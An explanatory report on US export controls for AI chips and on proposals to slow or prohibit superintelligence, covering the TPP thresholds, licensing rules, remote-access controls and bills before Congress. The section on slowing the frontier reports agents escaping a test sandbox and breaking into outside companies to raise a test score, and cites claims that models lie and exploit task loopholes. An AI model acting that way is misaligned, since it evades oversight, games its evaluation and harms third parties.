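# US export controls and international agreements to prevent superintelligence

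## Superintelligence and the three aims of American policy

Superintelligence is AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, but many AI companies say they aim to surpass humans at every cognitive task. Most work on frontier models, the most capable at a given time, takes place in the United States and China. The United States has two main ways to influence that work abroad. Export controls forbid sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, or to foreign persons, without a government licence. International agreements bind other states to limits that the United States would usually have to accept as well. Supporters of either tool often have different aims. Some want the United States to stay ahead of China, some want frontier development to slow everywhere, and some want to forbid superintelligence until its builders can show that it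 is safe.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) uses nearly the same definition. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to AI progress. It distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains. AGI worries MIRI mostly because it could lead to superintelligence. A system as good as a human researcher could do AI research, including developing its own successor, and MIRI thinks this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. MIRI would therefore stop progress some way short of superintelligence, before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research.

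Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" to mean all AI, down to a customer-service chatbot, which is far broader than what researchers mean by the word. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake (Khaama Press, *Trump Says US Will Officially Rename AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*). Three days later the White House published a fact sheet on the results of Trump's summit with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. It said the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" and would open a channel for "SI incidents" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The dialogue need not be about preventing anything,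 though readers who know the researchers' meaning could take it for a negotiation about preventing superintelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was not clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Spelling is a fair guide to which meaning is intended, since researchers mostly write one word and the White House writes two.

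### Why governments reach for chips

An AI model consists largely of weights, a huge collection of adjustable numbers. In training, a developer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its output. Inference means running the finished model. Both use compute, the computing power of specialised chips. Training runs are usually measured by their total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model they class as near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

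Nvidia's H100, the chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak in a number format common in training. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that peak, 4 × 10²⁴ operations would take roughly 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 3,900 H100s running for thirty days. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, roughly $500,000 for sixteen chips, the chips alone would cost about $120 million.

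Purchases of that size are hard to hide, and only a few firms can fill them. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so a government with influence over a handful of companies has influence over nearly everyone's supply. Governments have no comparable control over algorithms or model weights. Algorithms are ideas, which researchers take with them when they change jobs. Weights are stored as a file, and if a developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the resulting open-weight model and no government can recall it. AI companies disagree about how much that matters. Willison (2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic did not sign an industry letter praising open models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that such models could be used in cyberattacks and biological attacks, but added that the company had never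 advocated a ban.

Limiting access to chips becomes somewhat less effective at restraining AI development over time, because better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute. A limit that holds a developer back this year will hold it back less in three years.

### Staying ahead of China

The Trump administration's stated priority is to keep America's lead over China in AI. On 14 September 2026 Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Reuters reported the remark in *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, published by The Straits Times. At the UN eight days later, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. More than twenty governments, most of them European, had just asked for binding safeguards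 on frontier models, and according to Khaama Press neither the United States nor China joined them.

His tone has since shifted a little. On 20 November, after a trip to Asia, he told reporters that super intelligence (again his name for AI in general) "may be too super", and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when talks on them would start. Without such details, the announcement does not replace the earlier policy.

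The argument for putting America's lead first assumes that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever America decides. If that is right, the country that gets there first chooses how carefully to build it and gains whatever military and economic power comes with it, so it is better for that country to be a democracy than a one-party state. On this view, restraint would hand the lead to any rival that declines to join in. It would also delay benefits that could be large. Amodei, who wants to slow down, still thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and cures would come too late for people who die during a delay. The argument depends mostly on its premise that somebody will build the technology anyway, which is much more plausible if America stops alone than if an agreement stops China too.

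In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if all American developers stopped, the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. AI has progressed a good deal since then, and Amodei says it has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026 because AI now does more of the work of building AI. At that speed, a six-month lead would represent more progress than it did in 2025, but the lead may now be longer or shorter than six months. Trump claimed at the UN in September 2026 that the United States had a significant lead, but reports of his speech give no figure for it.

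### Slowing the frontier to gain time

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. The next day the blogger thezvi reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, with 1,224 signatures, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that the signatories included senior executives. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

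In thezvi's copy, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, so that society has the option later. They did not call for a slowdown itself. They turned to the government because no company can do this alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem in its title. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind while the others keep advancing the frontier.

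Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for his change of mind. One is recursive self-improvement, which he says is starting to happen across the industry. The other is an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

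He also considers what researchers could do with the time a slowdown would give them. He thinks they could have done "not much" with the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so studying them for such dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in the relevant ways, and researchers can learn from them. He thinks "an extra year or two" spent on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the ends their makers intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

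Amodei's plan has three parts: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify it. Training would continue throughout. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked instead for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the September essay. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws had already written that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

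Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also doubts that the industry should police itself, a concern that legislation would partly address. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that limits may protect incumbents, because large firms can bear the cost of compliance more easily than newcomers. It also objects that in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears that look overblown today. The first objection is serious. The second shows that developers can misjudge a danger in advance, but that is little reason to discount an attack on outside companies that has already happened.

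### Forbidding superintelligence until it is safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported building it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement. In the institute's own polling, 64 percent agreed and 5 percent supported the status quo, though these figures deserve some caution because the institute was campaigning for the ban.

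MIRI makes the longer argument and has drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that because a modern model's behaviour comes from up to trillions of weights set by training, rather than from code written line by line, engineers cannot tell from the weights why the model acted as it did, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. They add that models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts. They expect that the harder failures will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from the mistake, so engineers could not make these systems safe in the usual way, by letting them fail and fixing them. They think humanity can probably survive the other dangers of AI but would plausibly not survive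 losing control to a superintelligence.

They add that a 10 percent chance of extinction would already be unacceptable, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences put at least a 10 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome if AI outperforms humans at every task. These figures are opinions rather than measurements. The argument doesn't depend on them, though, because nuclear regulators impose strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. To rebut it, a sceptic has to show that the chance is tiny, which is harder than showing that it is unknown.

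MIRI acknowledges that a halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. It also says that the political will for a halt does not exist. MIRI expects the halt to last as long as the alignment problem requires, potentially decades. Amodei, by contrast, believes that people can build AI safely and that a year or two of study would make a large difference. A ban would sacrifice decades of medical progress for little benefit if he is right, but pacing would delay the disaster by only a year or two if MIRI is right. Nobody has yet aligned a system as powerful as those in dispute, so neither side can cite a test that settles the question.

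### What a chip ban does for each aim

Suppose the United States bans all sales of advanced chips to China, and the ban works perfectly. Chinese developers fall further behind, and a gap of six months grows to, say, eighteen. This is a clear success for anyone who wants the United States to keep its lead. But American developers train as fast as before, and perhaps faster, because they can now buy the chips that would have gone to China. If an American company is on course to build the first superintelligence, the ban does not delay it.

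Slowing the American frontier requires rules that bind American companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction, and it proposes domestic regulation. A chip ban can help only indirectly, by widening America's lead over China and so giving it more time to slow down. Amodei wants a slowdown of a year or two, but on the 2025 estimate, America could stop by itself for only about six months before a Chinese company drew level. In his September essay, he asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports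 his forecast that such measures would widen America's lead significantly over three to five years. It also reports the reply of Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who finds it contradictory to seek both China's cooperation and its containment. The two aims are logically compatible, but together they make a poor offer to Beijing.

A prohibition on superintelligence must include China, because a ban that binds only cautious countries leaves the others free to continue. MIRI's draft keeps export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs, the same legal instrument Washington now uses against China, but applies them to states outside a coalition that China would help run.

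Officials who want to keep the American lead in AI still disagree about banning chip sales to China. According to KJZZ, as of November 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish. Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and could accept it getting none, but warned that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves."

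## How US export controls on AI chips work

The Commerce Department controls China's access to American AI chips by granting or refusing export licences. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it this power over dual-use items, meaning civilian goods, software and knowledge that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, and Congress has delegated part of that power to the executive branch in four general export statutes since 1949, as Khawam explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). An administration can therefore loosen or tighten controls on chip sales by changing a regulation, without a vote in Congress, though Congress can overrule it by passing a law. The Trump administration loosened controls on sales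 to China this way in January 2026, and by December Congress was close to tightening them by statute.

### From a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese buyer

Suppose a company in Shanghai orders a thousand H200s, an Nvidia chip with the same processing speed as the H100 but faster memory. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and a server built around them could reach Shanghai without entering the United States. American law still applies because of a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that a foreign company makes with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. Leading chip factories all use American tools, so in practice the rule for AI chips covers all the good ones, and it applies worldwide. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a controlled chip stays under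 American jurisdiction even after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

The exporter next looks up the product on the Commerce Control List. A chip falls under entry 3A090 if it meets a performance test for advanced AI chips, which the H200 easily does. Computers that contain such chips fall under entry 4A090.

Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. China is in Country Group D:5, the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, along with Russia and Iran, and BIS treats Macau the same way. The location of the buyer's headquarters matters too. Selling to a Malaysian subsidiary of the Shanghai company requires a licence because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is Chinese. BIS wrote that test into its rules in October 2023, but enforcement was uncertain for a time after May 2025. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports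 that the Commerce Department announced in weekend guidance that it would enforce the requirement against Chinese companies located outside China.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people who need a licence for many items that others in their country can buy without one. On 23 November 2026 it added seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). To stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, BIS extended the restrictions in September 2025 to any firm at least half owned by listed ones, but six weeks later it suspended the change until 10 November 2026. The suspension followed trade talks with China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*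 (2025). This suggests that Washington will bargain over at least some of its export controls.

The seller must also consider what the buyer will do with the goods. Some uses require a licence wherever the buyer is, if the seller has "knowledge" of them. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid this requirement by not asking.

If the order needs a licence, BIS reviews the application under a policy it has announced in advance. BIS may presume approval, presume denial or judge case by case. Until January 2026 it presumed denial for H200s going to China, so the Shanghai company would almost certainly not have received the chips. BIS now reviews such orders case by case, under conditions that depend partly on the same performance figure used to list the chip.

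### The performance test

The export controls use a figure called total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula as twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers. A multiply-accumulate, which is most of what an AI chip does, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula doubles the rate because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations.

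An H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers. Each counts as two operations, which gives the roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second of the previous section. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same. The formula includes bit length so that a chipmaker cannot change the score by choosing a different number format.

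Since October 2023, a chip has counted as advanced if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also counts if its performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a company could split one restricted chip into several small unrestricted ones. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

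Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below all of these thresholds. It performs 74 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates a second, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 below the lower tier's threshold of 2,400. Its density is about 2.9, also just below the threshold of 3.2.

The table compares these chips with the 4,800 and 21,000 thresholds. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences to export chips below 21,000 to China. The figures for chips other than the H20 are National Law Review's approximations.

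| Chip | TPP | Compared with 4,800 | Compared with 21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | about half | below |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3.3 times | below |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 3.3 times | below |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 4.4 times | below, by 81 points |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 7.5 times | 1.7 times |

An H20's TPP is about 15 percent of an H100's. But TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, which is higher on the H20. Training depends heavily on processing speed, while a chip generating text for users often spends much of its time waiting for memory. A chip with a low TPP can therefore be quite good at inference, which matters more as developers use more compute to run their models.

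### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first set a performance threshold for AI chips on 7 October 2022, in a rule that also covered chipmaking equipment. It justified the rule on military grounds. The GAO, Congress's audit office, noted in *Export Controls* (2024) that advanced chips can, for example, model nuclear explosions. BIS has given military and intelligence reasons for its chip rules ever since and has not presented the rules as a way to prevent superintelligence.

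The 2022 test covered a chip only if it combined high processing power with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia soon sold versions for China with slower connections and nearly the same processing power. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with performance density and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to catch shipments through third countries, as described in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia then produced the H20, which complied with the new limits. Chipmakers can design products just below any fixed threshold, and BIS took a year to revise this one.

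The Biden administration's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, was published on 15 January 2025 and was much more ambitious. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that sorted countries into three groups. The United States and eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, would have had almost unrestricted access. China and the other embargoed countries would have had none. Every other country would have had a national quota measured in TPP. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel and Poland in this middle group and compares the scheme to the Allies' rationing in the First World War.

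Small orders would have been exempt from the quota, and a single buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large cloud companies could have obtained a general authorisation to build abroad, but would have had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced models.

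Industry and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The rule's supporters wanted to keep the United States and its partners ahead, but a worldwide quota on compute is also closer to what a limit on superintelligence would need than a ban aimed at one rival. The rule would have let the US government track where most of the world's new AI chips went. However, its quotas did not limit American companies at home, and those companies were the most likely to reach superintelligence first.

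### The H20 ban and the H200 licences

In April 2025 the administration banned sales of the H20 to China. The chip was still below the published performance thresholds, so Commerce imposed the ban by informing Nvidia directly that it needed a licence. BIS can do this with any product it considers too risky. This makes the system faster than the published rules imply, but also less predictable. By July the administration had said it would allow the sales after all.

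In December it went further and announced it would permit sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for Chinese chipmakers to have the market to themselves. By his reasoning, a ban costs American firms revenue and helps fund Huawei's research, while selling the chips keeps China dependent on a supplier that Washington controls.

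The argument is reasonable if China stays dependent, but there is little sign that it intends to. Khawam quotes Wei Shaojun, a senior figure in China's semiconductor association, who said in January 2026 that imports would not weaken China's "determination to pursue independent innovation" and were meant to help it catch up. He might have said this anyway, but Beijing also told companies to hold off buying the H20 and reportedly made them buy domestic chips alongside imports, so the government seems to mean it. Chips that Nvidia has already delivered would also keep working if relations soured.

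BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January 2026. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that BIS may approve a sale to China if the chip's TPP is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is so close to the TPP limit that the limit appears to have been set to include it.

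The exporter must also certify that American customers have enough supply and that the sale will not delay their orders or take factory capacity from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each batch. According to the law firm Pillsbury, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers for use in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen its own users. The Treasury collects a 25 percent tariff, and critics have questioned whether it is legal.

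Khawam estimates that half of American sales would be nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, enough compute to train models that match or exceed the American frontier of early 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that no policy of selling such chips to China could be permissive, enforceable and safe at once, and that the US should sell none. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security doubted that anyone could verify the certifications, because a buyer can move chips once they are inside China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the terms as strict, telling Congress that Nvidia "must live with" them.

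Records that a House committee chairman released in November 2026 show that by 11 May the department had licensed the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. Tencent was to get 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, though the Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies. As of 11 May the sellers had not yet delivered any of these chips, and Nvidia has since said that it stopped selling H200s under licence. So by late 2026 the approvals had added much less to Chinese compute than 880,000 chips would have provided.

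### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese developer that cannot buy chips can rent them from cloud companies, which sell computing time over the internet. A Shanghai company could train a model on H100s in Malaysia without importing any. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power in this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As the chip controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but renting was simpler, and most lawyers thought it was legal.

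BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since 19 November 2026, requires a seller to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings. BIS calls the chips "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors", using the administration's new name for AI in general.

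Twelve million TPP is equivalent to 758 H100s. On the previous section's estimate, a training run of DeepSeek-R1's size would take about 3,900 H100s running for one month. At the same efficiency, 758 would take five months, so the rule would not stop a Chinese company from renting enough compute to train another R1. A run ten times as large would take more than four years. The threshold therefore hampers frontier training without restricting ordinary business use. But it seems inconsistent with the H200 licences. If all 880,000 approved chips were H200s, they would provide more than 1,100 times the computing power that now requires a licence when a Chinese company rents it.

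BIS wants the seller to know its customer's customers. A data centre operator must be able to show who uses its chips and who owns those users. If it cannot or will not, the law presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. An operator that begins renting above the threshold after the chips arrive needs its own licence. Operators that were already doing so before publication have 90 days from 19 November to get one. BIS also counts indirect access, such as renting to a non-Chinese firm that is training a model for a Chinese one.

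The rule's data-centre control applies everywhere outside the United States, including in allied countries, with no exception for American cloud companies operating abroad. A separate provision requires a licence for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. American companies are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports. BIS names only those five countries in its summary, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. The two accounts may be compatible, because the Emirates already belonged to a group of countries covered by the 2023 rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the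 new rule restores the earlier requirements for that group.

The rule has two gaps. National Law Review concludes that a Chinese company can still rent chips in an American data centre without triggering the rule, because those chips have never left the country. The rule also does not apply to computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos or products for a customer. A firm must report that use to BIS, and someone will have to check that the same cluster is not also training a language model.

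BIS may also lack the authority for part of the rule. The 2018 Act covers exports of goods, software and technology, but renting out a computer is a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to add this power, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress had not passed. BIS can reply that it is regulating the chips and how their owners use them. That argument seems strong for chips that have not yet been shipped, and weaker for chips that an operator legally received years ago.

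In the preamble, BIS also claimed that some of these rentals had been illegal all along. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. BIS now interprets this to include a data centre that provides more than 50 percent of its computing power to such an entity, and it advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. National Law Review argues, with some justification, that the claim is hard to reconcile with the government's earlier conduct.

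The rule also reflects a division inside the administration. BIS's announcement (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. The wording is consistent with the disagreement between Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over chip sales.

### The machines that make chips

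Cutting China off from American chips gives it a reason to make its own, as Trump has warned. The United States therefore also tries to keep China from buying chipmaking equipment, but it depends on other governments to do this because American, Japanese and Dutch companies dominate the market. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. The Dutch government licensed the export of one to a Chinese customer in 2018 but let the licence lapse in 2019 under American pressure, and ASML never shipped the machine. Tokyo Electron of Japan makes other essential tools. If Washington restricted only American firms, Chinese factories could buy many of the same kinds of tool from Dutch and Japanese competitors.

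The American controls began in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own the next year. In October 2023, BIS added controls on equipment for making certain chips below 16 nanometres, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch controls. In December 2024 it added eight new entries to the control list, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The package restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside the processor, and added two foreign direct product rules that reach equipment made abroad. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the aim is to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. BIS exempted equipment shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, relying on their governments to run comparable controls.

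A Chinese company might design its own AI chip and have TSMC make it in Taiwan, perhaps by ordering through an intermediary with no obvious link to it. Since January 2025 BIS has required foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. A foundry can do this if the chip's designer is on a list approved by BIS. The November 2026 rule removes some of the other ways for designers from China and certain other countries. Israel is not the rule's target, but Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers who don't already have approval will face immediate disruption.

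TSMC has strong reasons to comply with US export controls because it needs American tools and sells to American customers. The Dutch and Japanese governments also have reasons to cooperate, but they bear much of the cost. The US government can claim jurisdiction over a Dutch machine that contains American technology, but if it does so too often, ASML and its suppliers will have a reason to redesign the machines without American parts.

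### The GAIN AI Act and the three acts in the defence bill

Congress first tried to limit the administration's discretion with the GAIN AI Act of 2025. The bill, backed by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have given American customers priority for advanced chips over buyers in China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

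Nvidia argued that the bill would restrict competition around the world and addressed a problem that did not exist, because the company never deprived American customers to supply others. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. A related worry is that a queue for every export order would slow sales and push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Sacks objected to strict controls generally for the same reason.

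Supporters could answer that if American customers were never short of chips, putting them first would require little of Nvidia beyond paperwork, and that if they were short, every chip sold to China was one an American company had wanted. The administration later accepted much of this reasoning. Its H200 rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China do not delay American orders, which would be pointless if such delays could not happen. Huang also moved toward this view, saying at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Senator Banks asked him why Nvidia had then spent what the senator said was $5 million fighting the bill. Huang said he did not recall calling the bill detrimental and did not know its details.

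By then Congress was working on stronger measures. In a December 2026 Business Standard article, Eastland reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had just approved adding three acts to the 2027 defence bill, and that his was the last consent needed. As of 4 December, the final text had not been released and neither chamber had voted on it. The House had passed its own version of the bill in July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate had failed to open debate, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the acts had a good chance of becoming law, but their details could still change.

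The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict the chips themselves. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–2 in January 2026 would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing chips such as the H200 for China. Congress could have blocked the sale by joint resolution. The procedure comes from the law on arms exports. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under that law, but none has stopped a sale, mostly because a president can veto them. The notice would have forced the administration to defend its licences in public, but probably not to withdraw them.

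The January bill was much stricter about chips more powerful than an H200, which Commerce would have had to refuse to license. Commerce would also have had to refuse any chip above the lower thresholds that was first marketed after 1 January 2026, so that Nvidia could not design a new chip to fit between the two limits, much as it had designed the H20 to fit earlier rules. The bill also set limits for memory bandwidth, which might have covered the H20 itself. Sacks reposted a description of the bill as an assault on presidential authority with the comment "Correct."

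The later version would mainly ban the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and it would also restrict remote access to advanced chips. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. This difference matters a lot to anyone who wants to keep America ahead, because a ban enacted at the end of 2026 that lapsed after 18 months would end in mid-2028, when Blackwell chips would be old but could still train powerful models. Either form would bind the administration more tightly than a regulation does. Trump has often said that China should not get Blackwells, and a law would require him and his successor to follow that policy. Congress's explicit backing for controls on remote access would also help BIS if a company challenged its November rule in court.

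The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor the stock, to prevent diversion to China. A licence specifies where a chip is supposed to go, but the exporter may have little evidence of where it is a year later. Nvidia and other members of an industry group had said that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. In the week of the December hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for government audits. This weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, though software that works for cooperative customers may still fail when a customer tries to deceive it.

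Under the MATCH Act, American officials would first negotiate with key allies to restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. The administration would then have to impose controls on foreign companies itself. An earlier draft would have banned firms such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, which could have hurt Chinese factories quickly because the machines need regular maintenance. The revised bill lets the firms keep servicing them with American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, so the Dutch government would have a lot to lose in the negotiations.

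## What the chip controls have achieved

By about the end of 2025, China had access to roughly a seventh of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies had smuggled in or rented abroad about half of that share. These figures come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tried to count every chip by how China got it. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power.

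| Route | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

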